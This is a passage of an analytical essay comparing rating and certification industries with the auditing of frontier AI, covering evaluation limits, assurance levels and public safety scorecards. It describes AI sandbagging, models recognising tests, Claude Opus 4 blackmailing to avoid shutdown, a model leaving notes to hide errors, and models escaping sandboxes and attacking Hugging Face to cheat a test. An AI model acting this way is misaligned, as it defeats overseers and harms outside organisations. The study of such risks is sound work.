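Clark and Hadfield describe two responses by retailers. American companies, including Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which set standards for supply contracts and inspected factories. European companies, including H&M, formed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which went further by making commitments enforceable through arbitration and putting union representatives on a board chaired by someone from the UN's International Labour Organization. This gave representatives of the workers at risk some power over the inspections. Ordinary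 factory audits continued alongside both schemes.

### What is established about Delve

Many businesses will not buy software from a supplier without a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on how the supplier protects data. Delve, an American start-up, sold software that gathers evidence for these reports and passes it to accountants. Investors valued the company at about $300 million.

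In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer, accused Delve of fraud, alleging in *Delve* (2026) that the company had convinced hundreds of customers they met standards when they did not. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the accusations included inventing board minutes and test results, and writing audit conclusions before any accountant had looked at the evidence. The writer also claimed that Delve's partner audit firms approved its reports without independent checks, and that 493 of 494 leaked drafts contained the same text, including the same grammatical errors.

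Delve denied issuing reports itself and said independent accountants were responsible for the final opinions. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve argued that overlap was normal because many companies adopt the same standard security controls, and that its templates were only starting points for customers to check and complete. It also called the accusations a smear campaign based on selected screenshots.

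Delve's chief operating officer confirmed on 4 April that the company had parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator. Blasting News' *Delve si separa da Y Combinator* (2026) reports that Delve's chief executive apologised to customers and admitted that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve offered free new audits and security tests. None of this establishes that its accountants signed reports without checking anything.

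The matching text doesn't settle the question either, because two honest reports might list the same controls in the same words, and even repeat a template's grammatical errors. A conclusion written before the examination would be much more serious, and proving it would require dated drafts and the accountants' working papers. But the arrangement is risky whether or not the allegations are true. The supplier wants a report quickly and cheaply, Delve profits by providing it, and the customer who relies on the report usually sees only the finished document. Delve's defence also divides responsibility among its software, the supplier and the accountant, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who was supposed to catch a false statement.

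### Schemes that closed

Some ratings disappear after a failure. In 2009 several large American food companies launched Smart Choices, a green tick for healthier products. Companies paid up to $100,000 a year to take part. The tick soon appeared on Froot Loops, a cereal about 41% sugar by weight. Nutritionists ridiculed the scheme, Connecticut's attorney general opened an investigation, and the Food and Drug Administration warned about misleading labels on the front of packages. Smart Choices suspended operations in October, within months of its launch, and never returned.

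No law, insurer or large buyer required the tick, so a food company lost nothing by dropping it. Shoppers could also see the mistake by reading the sugar content on the box. By contrast, TRUSTe, the privacy certifier in Edelman's study, survived a serious failure, and its customers still had a use for privacy paperwork. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. It agreed to pay $200,000 and later changed its name to TrustArc.

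In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked about 190 countries on how easy they made it to run a company. Governments had changed laws to improve their rankings. Outside investigators found that staff had altered data in ways that benefited China and Saudi Arabia, among others, after pressure from senior officials. China's support mattered to the Bank at the time because the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. Kristalina Georgieva, a former senior official at the Bank, denied the findings about her.

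The Bank paid for the ranking from general funds rather than charging countries, but it still had a conflict of interest because it depended on some of those countries in other ways. This funding also made the ranking easier to end, because it was a small part of the Bank's work and keeping it would have put the Bank's wider reputation at risk. A donor-funded AI scorecard could end the same way if its host came to see it as a liability.

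### Comparing the cases

| Industry or scheme | Who first wanted it | Who came to pay | Large failure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | Bond investors | Issuers | Mortgage bonds, 2007–08 | The three largest agencies kept most of the market |
| Company auditing | Shareholders and lenders | Audited companies | Enron, 2001 | One firm collapsed and the law required more auditing |
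| Underwriters Laboratories | Fire insurers | Manufacturers | Deceptive approval of circuit breakers, disclosed in 1980 | UL continued to grow |
| Ship classification | Marine insurers | Shipowners | *Erika*, 1999 | The societies survived under closer supervision |
| EU device certification | Governments | Manufacturers | PIP implants, 2010 | The law added surprise visits |
| Factory certification | Clothing brands | Often the factory | Ali Enterprises, 2012 | Brands kept using audits, and some built stricter schemes |
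| SOC 2 reports | Business customers | Software suppliers | Allegations against Delve, 2026 | Delve lost a backer, but customers still ask for reports |
| Smart Choices | Food companies | Food companies | Approval of sugary cereal, 2009 | Closed within months |
| *Doing Business* | The World Bank | The World Bank | Altered data, found by 2021 | Closed by its owner |

In several of the oldest rating and certification industries, the people who would lose money if a rating was wrong paid for it at first, and the companies being rated paid later. This changed because readers can share a rating without paying, whereas a company that needs a good grade to sell something can't avoid the fee. METR and other donor-funded evaluators might face the same pressure to charge the companies they evaluate if their donors lost interest and customers began to demand certificates.

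A rating tends to last if somebody with power over the rated company insists on seeing one, whether that is a regulator, a pension fund or a large customer. Smart Choices lacked that support. Legal reliance explains why companies kept buying audits after Enron and why device makers kept buying certificates after PIP, but it doesn't explain every case. Investors bought Moody's manuals before any law referred to them, and SOC 2 reports and factory audits depend mainly on buyers' demands.

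Requiring a rating does little for its accuracy unless whoever requires it also checks it. State insurance regulators needed a rating on every bond and for years accepted whatever a registered agency supplied, but port authorities compare ships' certificates with their actual condition.

Insurers with money at stake seem to help raters stay accurate more than they help them survive. They gave UL and the early ship registers a reason to grade accurately, and fires and wrecks happened often enough to show when a grade was wrong. However, insurers can misjudge risk like everyone else when losses are rare and arrive together. The insurer AIG had a great deal of money at stake when it sold protection against losses on mortgage securities before 2008, and it needed a government rescue. An insurer covering AI catastrophes would be closer to AIG's position than to that of a fire insurer in the 1890s.

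Quick, visible failures do not reliably end a rating industry. Factory certification continued after the Karachi fire, partly because the people who died were not the certifiers' customers. Visible failures appear to matter most when the people who use ratings can trace them to a particular rater and take their business elsewhere. European port records make this possible for ships. The Smart Choices food label failed quickly because shoppers could see the error on the same box as the tick.

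A lack of substitutes protects individual firms as well as industries. Andersen's clients could move to four other large firms when it failed. After KPMG, one of those four, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large firms. The three credit rating agencies had a further advantage in 2008 because they had all made much the same mistake, so an investor who lost faith in Moody's had little reason to think S&P was better.

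A rater may therefore be safer being wrong along with all its competitors than being wrong alone. This gives raters a reason to copy one another's methods, which makes their agreement less reassuring. AI evaluators that use the same tests could likewise all miss the same danger without losing clients to one another.

### The raters nobody remembers

These cases are a poor sample of all rating schemes. Schemes that became very large or failed spectacularly are easier to remember and study than those that quietly ran out of clients. A scheme that closes after two years may leave only a defunct website. Generalizing from the famous cases would therefore overstate how durable ratings are and how often dishonesty ends them.

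A complete list of raters from some earlier date would be a better guide. The seven agencies that the SEC recognised between 1975 and 2000 form a very small list of this kind. Four had disappeared by the end of that period, which White attributes to mergers, not scandals. If that is typical, small raters usually become part of larger ones, possibly ones whose grades they had been checking. In 2002, Moody's bought KMV, a small competitor paid by investors.

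Governments also influence which private raters there are to study. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine high-risk auditing regimes, most of them American. Public bodies did more of the work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. For example, they were heavily involved at every stage of certifying aircraft, but for radio devices they only supervised the private auditors who collected and judged the evidence.

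Stein and colleagues' comparison of the nine regimes suggests that private certifiers have lasted mostly in fields where their mistakes were easier to tolerate or find. Frontier AI has all four of the features that led governments to do more of the checking themselves in other fields, so the long life of private ship and product certifiers is a weaker precedent for it. The comparison cannot show that public auditors are better, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how well any of the regimes worked.

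## What an auditor can verify about an AI system or its developer

Stein and colleagues linked the cost of checking a company's claims, among other features, to government auditing. In AI, that cost depends heavily on the claim. An auditor might confirm in an afternoon that a model can solve a certain problem, but if the claim is that the model will behave well for the next year, it may still be unclear after that year whether the claim was true.

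Most of the claims that a developer might want an auditor to confirm fall into five kinds.

| Claim | What would show it to be false | Who could repeat the check | When an error would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task | Repeated failure under the reported conditions | Anyone with the same model, tools and task | Within days of a rerun |
| The developer followed a procedure | A missing record, a contradictory log or a witness | Anyone with access to the original records and staff | At the next inspection, or when an employee speaks up |
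| The model cannot do a task | One success, by any method | Anyone can try, but no number of failures settles it | When somebody finds a better method |
| The safeguards hold | One successful bypass | Testers with permission to attack the system | Any time from hours to years, since attackers may keep quiet |
| The model will behave well after release | Harmful behaviour in real use | Nobody, before the event; afterwards, mainly the developer | Possibly never, if the behaviour is rare or hidden |

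Claims about what a model can do are the easiest to check, although rerunning the tests can be expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluating several AI agents on the ExploitBench benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. They also warn that laboratory results may not hold when people use the same system at work.

Claims about procedure are harder to verify because the developer keeps the records. To check whether a company finished its safety tests before a release, an auditor can compare the dates in the logs with the release checklist and interview the staff involved, but may not notice if the company left something out of the records. Even a true claim can reveal little, since the developer may have chosen poor tests.

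### Why failed attempts prove so little

One success proves that a model can do a task, but failures only put an upper limit on its success rate. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3%. For n failures and no successes, the limit is roughly 3/n. At a 3% success rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

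Even that limit applies only to the instructions, tools and computing power used in the test. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but pointed out that Anthropic had not published results using very expensive supporting software, such as a program that runs the model 1,000 times and takes a vote. METR thought Opus 4 might plausibly manage hour-long programming tasks with such software. It did not think this made the model dangerous, because the method was costly and serious sabotage would require much more ability. Missing results of this kind would matter more for a model closer to a dangerous threshold.

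A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a biology test along with evidence that a high score would lead to some of its knowledge being removed. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* describes one run in which the model gave several wrong answers, then reasoned that this was probably a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly.

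Anthropic thought Opus 4 was unlikely to be sandbagging, partly because the company had trained it heavily for reliability and partly because a model that seemed weak would get fewer chances to do damage. METR replied that the training might have focused on short tasks, and that a model with bad intentions could benefit from misleading researchers about long-term trends.

Too little time makes a model look safer, because evaluators who put in less effort see the model fail at more of the tasks they test. NPR reports that AEF-1, a voluntary standard several evaluators have adopted, puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 business days or more, five times what SecureBio had to evaluate Astra.

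### From inability to safeguards

Developers used to rely heavily on low test scores to argue that their models were safe. They reasoned that if a model couldn't pass a biology quiz, it could hardly help anyone make a biological weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this argument weakened. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer then needs another reason to call it safe, usually that its safeguards will prevent misuse.

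Safeguards come in layers, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output, and a strong layer can hide a weak one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to switch safeguards off and test what remains. This also gives an upper estimate of the damage if every safeguard failed. Evaluators can also attack the safeguards under controlled conditions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR recently did this with OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models, and that OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another assessment.

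Like a failed capability test, a failed attack is limited evidence, because somebody else may succeed by trying harder. A real attacker who succeeds also has good reason not to publish the result, so an auditor who wrongly approved the safeguards might learn of the mistake only after an attack, if at all.

### Good behaviour and evaluation awareness

Tests of behaviour depend on the model acting in the test as it would in real use. A model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

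A test can lose much of its value if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave if it had the opportunity. The test exposes such a model 80% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and never if it does. If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If the model recognises it three-quarters of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 8%. Repeating the test won't help much if the model recognises it every time.

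*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, gives some of the best experimental evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, including o3, to reason about written rules against covert action before they acted. Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, explains that removing this awareness increased covert behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

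It is hard to say how often models recognise tests, because the measured rate evidently depends a great deal on the test. Hobbhahn gives a rate of 20.6% for an experimental model and 1–2% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but eWeek reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated 33% of the time in one version of Apollo's biology test. Figures from different tests therefore cannot show whether newer models recognise tests more often. They also count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

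In the 2025 review, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but its main disagreement was that misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual" and never appear in the model's written thoughts. METR still considered this unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that visible misbehaviour was becoming rarer in leading models, but that the reinforcement learning used to train commercial models increases reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the model predicts its grader will reward. A reward-seeking model could do well on a safety test without being safer elsewhere. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness has affected the results of behavioural tests.

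Tests can also exaggerate danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to elicit blackmail and tried repeatedly. Their result shows that the model can blackmail someone in an invented situation, but gives little idea of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Defenders of such tests say extreme examples help to identify real dangers, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the examples as forecasts.

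One way to check a behavioural test is to plant a known fault in a similar model and see whether the test finds it. Redwood Research argues that neither these exercises nor current tests of models' ability to deceive provide strong evidence for developers' claims that their alignment tests are reliable. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose during training, and testers may look harder if they know there is a fault.

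Experts differ on how useful behavioural tests still are. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is still fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. The two views are compatible, since Selsam was describing a trend.

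### How findings age

Some audit findings go out of date faster than others. If an auditor establishes that a developer ran a certain test in May, that stays true. But a finding that the model cannot do something may become false even if the developer never changes the model, because other people can build better software around it.

The UK's AI Security Institute describes a schedule that would repeat tests when:

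- a model surpasses the previous best on general tests of ability, during training or after release
- the developer changes a released system significantly, for example by adding web search or allowing customers to train it further
- outside developments, such as new software for AI agents, let users get more out of the model.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. This would protect readers from relying on an old certificate and auditors from blame for later changes. But if almost any update counted as a change, a developer would have an easy excuse to dismiss a finding, so auditors would need to decide beforehand which changes matter.

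### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's level of access to a model limits what they can check. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to a model and reads its responses. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the calculations it makes while answering. Gray-box access lies between the two. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for looking inside models to learn why they behave as they do. Apollo Research (May 2026) added evaluation awareness as a reason. If a model might be behaving differently because it recognizes a test, its internal workings may reveal more than its responses. However, researchers still understand those workings poorly, so access to them does not guarantee an answer.

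Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and method. At each higher level, the auditor has to take less on trust.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Confidence, and what the auditor still assumes | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off, and selected documents | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Already |
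| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access, samples of training and test logs, full safety arguments, interviews across the company | Months at least | Mostly direct evidence, but the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Very likely true, if the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
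| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, several independent audit teams | Continuous | Reliable even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat, unless it invents a wholly new method | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

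At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it reran a sample of the company's tests and got the same results. It would also confirm that the model it examined is the one customers are using. These checks could reveal that a company had reported only its favourable results, which an AAL-1 auditor would probably miss.

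In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of all the computing power a developer uses, along with records that prove how it trained each model. AAL-4 would also require checks of the hardware itself, and record-keeping software that is mathematically proven to work as specified. Their estimates of when each level could be reached assume that major investment begins soon.

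Higher levels mainly address the possibility that the company is hiding something, and do much less about problems that neither the company nor the auditor knows about. Brundage and colleagues accept that, even at AAL-3, the best available methods for making models behave well might have unknown weaknesses. An auditor could therefore prove that a developer had been completely honest and still not know how its model would act next year.

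### Evidence from before release

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late, because severe risks can arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers everywhere staff use the model. Apollo adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

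Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a more technical reason. A scheming model can escape detection only if it avoids obvious misbehaviour while its developers are watching and its reasoning is hard for researchers to follow. Both might be true of the final version but not of an earlier one, because training could first produce a bad tendency and then remove its visible signs. Developers do sometimes see worrying behaviour partway through training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

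Apollo proposes three ways to look for such problems, each with a different kind of access:

- *Checkpoint tests* examine saved versions of the model from different points in training. The developer can run them itself and return the results, but an evaluator with direct access can follow up on anything odd.
- *Data inspections* examine the material and rewards used in training. They can show whether training actually rewarded deception, which a test of the model's behaviour can't establish.
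- *Process reviews* examine what the developer did each time it noticed a problem.

Process reviews are needed because a developer's corrections during training could make the final model look better than it is. Suppose a developer notices alarming statements in a model's reasoning and trains it on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times could teach the model to write acceptable reasoning whatever it is about to do. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

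These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release, but they would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Training data is mainly valuable in bulk, so the developer can protect it by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. A training method is harder to protect because it may fit in a few sentences, which an evaluator can't forget after reading them. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small pieces of data.

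Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in the answer. Nobody has yet seen a fully scheming model emerge outside an experiment, which makes it hard to know what to look for. But the case for checking company controls and internal use doesn't depend on whether scheming is easier to detect during training.

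According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let six researchers from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months, with access to training checkpoints, relevant data and records of how OpenAI staff intervened in training. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers, that strong tests do not make it do so, that it never tried to during internal use, and that monitoring would detect reasoning about subversion. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had already set out much the same claims. In length and access, the project looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1, but it covers only certain models and periods.

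Some of the four claims are easier to check than others. A single log entry could disprove the claim that a model did not attempt subversion during internal use, but the absence of such an entry proves little unless the logs are complete and the monitoring works. The claim about tests is hard to verify because of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Four separate claims are still more useful to an auditor than a general assurance that risk is low, because the auditor can disprove one without having to disprove the others.

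### The drift towards paperwork

In the earlier threshold for honesty, the chance of exposure may be high for a claim about what a model can do, but close to zero for a prediction that it will behave well. An auditor's reputation can't suffer from an error that nobody can demonstrate, and in such cases it can't gain from accuracy either.

Honest auditors may also be tempted to check documents instead of assessing how a model will behave, because a question that a document can settle takes less work to answer, and the answer is easier to defend afterwards. If a model causes a disaster, an auditor who confirmed that the developer had completed its safety checklist can truthfully say that it had. Developers may prefer such audits too, since they know what the auditor will ask for. Over time, the audit could come to cover only what auditors can safely confirm, while the public still reads the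 certificate as a judgement about danger. Brundage and colleagues list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among the main challenges for AI auditing. Something similar happened with PIP, whose certifier had no general duty to look at the purchase records.

An auditor can also narrow its conclusion until nobody can refute it. "We found no evidence of danger in three weeks" remains true even if somebody demonstrates the danger a week later. This wording is honest and better than claiming too much, but a hurried reader may take it to mean that the danger does not exist.

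Process checks are still useful. At AAL-2, they can reveal careless work, weak security, selective reporting and gaps between a company's policy and its practice. They also force a company to make specific statements that a colleague or a document could later contradict if they were false, unlike a vague claim that "the risk is very low." Before its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. It later asked whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report through whistleblowing channels.

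The same review suggests that checking an argument can improve it. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in Anthropic's report. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, and Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier points in the report it published. The argument and evidence improved, but these numbers don't show whether the model became safer. METR could also confirm that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately, which readers of the public version could not check.

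A process check is useful only if the company could fail it. Confirming that a company has a testing policy is mostly a formality, while rerunning a sample of its tests might show that the published results were wrong. Apollo's process reviews could reveal more about a model than another behavioural test would, because they show how the developer produced the model's good behaviour.

Stein and colleagues recommend that private auditors, under public supervision, do most governance and security audits and most black-box tests. Government bodies would take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Incentives also give this division some support, because private auditors would mostly do work in which a second inspector could catch their mistakes. However, a private auditor with black-box access might still certify that a model cannot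 do something dangerous, and a second inspector might not be able to catch that mistake. A government auditor could not predict a model's future behaviour any better, but it would not need the developer to hire it again.

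## Whether safety scores predict later harm

After a few years, anyone can compare old safety scores with what happened, even though no auditor can confirm in advance that a model will behave well. A score that predicts harm should rank companies or models correctly, so that those with better scores go on to cause less harm. Statisticians call this discrimination. If the score also states a level of risk, that level should match how often the harm occurs, which statisticians call calibration.

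A safety score can be well calibrated without ranking developers correctly, and vice versa. Suppose that 5% of developers have a serious incident each year. A rater that puts every developer's risk at 5% is perfectly calibrated, because the predicted rate matches the actual one, but its scores don't help anyone choose between developers. Another rater might rank developers correctly but give the riskiest a 1% chance of an incident when the true figure is 20%. A customer could still use the ranking to choose a developer, but an insurer that relied on the 1% figure would set that developer's premium far too low.

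### What bond defaults show

S&P has tracked defaults among the companies it rates since 1981. On average, about 0.3% of companies rated AAA have defaulted within five years, compared with roughly 1.5% of those rated BBB, 17% of those rated B and 46% of those rated CCC or lower. The ratings have been a good guide to which companies are riskier, but not to how many will default in a given year. About 0.3% of B-rated companies defaulted in 2007 and about 11% in 2009.

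Credit ratings greatly understated the risk of some collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were bundles of other debts, often the riskier slices of mortgage bonds. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that S&P gave its AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28% of them did, more than 200 times the forecast rate.

Ordinary mortgage bonds did better. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that AAA-rated American mortgage bonds issued privately up to 2008 had lost an average of only 2.3% of their value by 2013. The worst errors were in the more complex product, with which S&P had the least experience. Its models also underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide.

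Within each CDO, the AAA slice was still safer than the slices below it, because its owners were paid first. So an investor could have relied on a correct ranking and still lost heavily. S&P used the same letter grades for CDOs and companies, but the long record of company ratings was not a test of the models it used for CDOs.

### What road deaths show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashes cars in a laboratory and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In a 2011 study, its researchers Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund compared the side-impact ratings with deaths on American roads. When another vehicle struck the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Drivers of acceptable cars were 64% less likely to die, and drivers of marginal cars 49%, so the ratings ranked the cars correctly. The institute was checking its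 own work, but it used government records of deaths that other researchers can examine.

Crash ratings have advantages that AI ratings lack. The test closely resembles a real crash, and a car cannot recognise a test and behave differently. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year, and the police record those deaths whether or not the manufacturer cooperates. A car also stays much the same after the test, unlike an AI model.

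Even so, manufacturers learned to design for the test. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes in which the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. In 2016 it repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The original ratings were accurate for drivers but would have misled anyone who assumed passengers had the same protection. AI developers can train models for published benchmarks in the same way.

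### The public AI safety scores

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests of dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Donors fund the institute, and the most notable is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made a very large gift in 2021.

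The table combines these scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, with those from the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
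| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The top three companies kept their order, but the scores of lower-ranked companies changed a lot. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. The company may have changed that much, but reviewers who choose their own weights could also produce such swings. xAI's score fell sharply in an edition for which it did not return the institute's questionnaire, so the missing response may explain part of the drop. Letter grades can also make small changes look larger, as when OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points.

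Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models (*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify, while most of the highest-ranked companies keep theirs on their own computers. The objection is partly valid for indicators about company procedures, but downloadable models also did worst in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how models behave as autonomous agents, according to Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026).

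SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies only on their written plans for managing severe risks. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. AI Lab Watch, a project by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, also put Anthropic first. Like SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores written plans. It rates those of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation, finance and other industries.

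Other scorecards are narrower. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, tests how well models' safeguards resist attack (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose.

| Scorecard | What it measures | Who runs or funds it | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of nine companies | Future of Life Institute, from donations | July 2026 |
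| SaferAI's ratings | Written plans for managing risk | SaferAI, a nonprofit | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Efforts to avert catastrophe | Zach Stein-Perlman | September 2025 |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Behaviour of models on 17 benchmarks | Gray Swan, a security company, from its own money | December 2026 |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Strength of models' safeguards | FAR.AI, a nonprofit | 2026 |
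| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure, on 100 indicators | Stanford University researchers | December 2025 |

Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, but it is not a disinterested rater, because one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

SaferAI's 2025 ratings and the July 2025 AI Safety Index have five companies in common. They rank eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order, and the other two pairs both include Meta. Two random orderings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the scorecards measure the same thing. They are also not fully independent, because the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas, although the institute's own reviewers assign the grades.

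Nobody can check the calibration of these scores, because a C+ does not correspond to any stated chance of an incident. SaferAI's percentages show how well a plan meets a list of criteria, not how likely an incident is, so only the ranking can be compared with later events.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails and confined them to a sealed environment for an internal cyber test. The models escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test, and OpenAI took several days to notice. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more powerful unreleased model.

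The disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, beginning as early as April. One model had uploaded malicious code to a software repository. ITPro reports that incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic involved "misconfigurations" traced to the same outside testing firm, Irregular.

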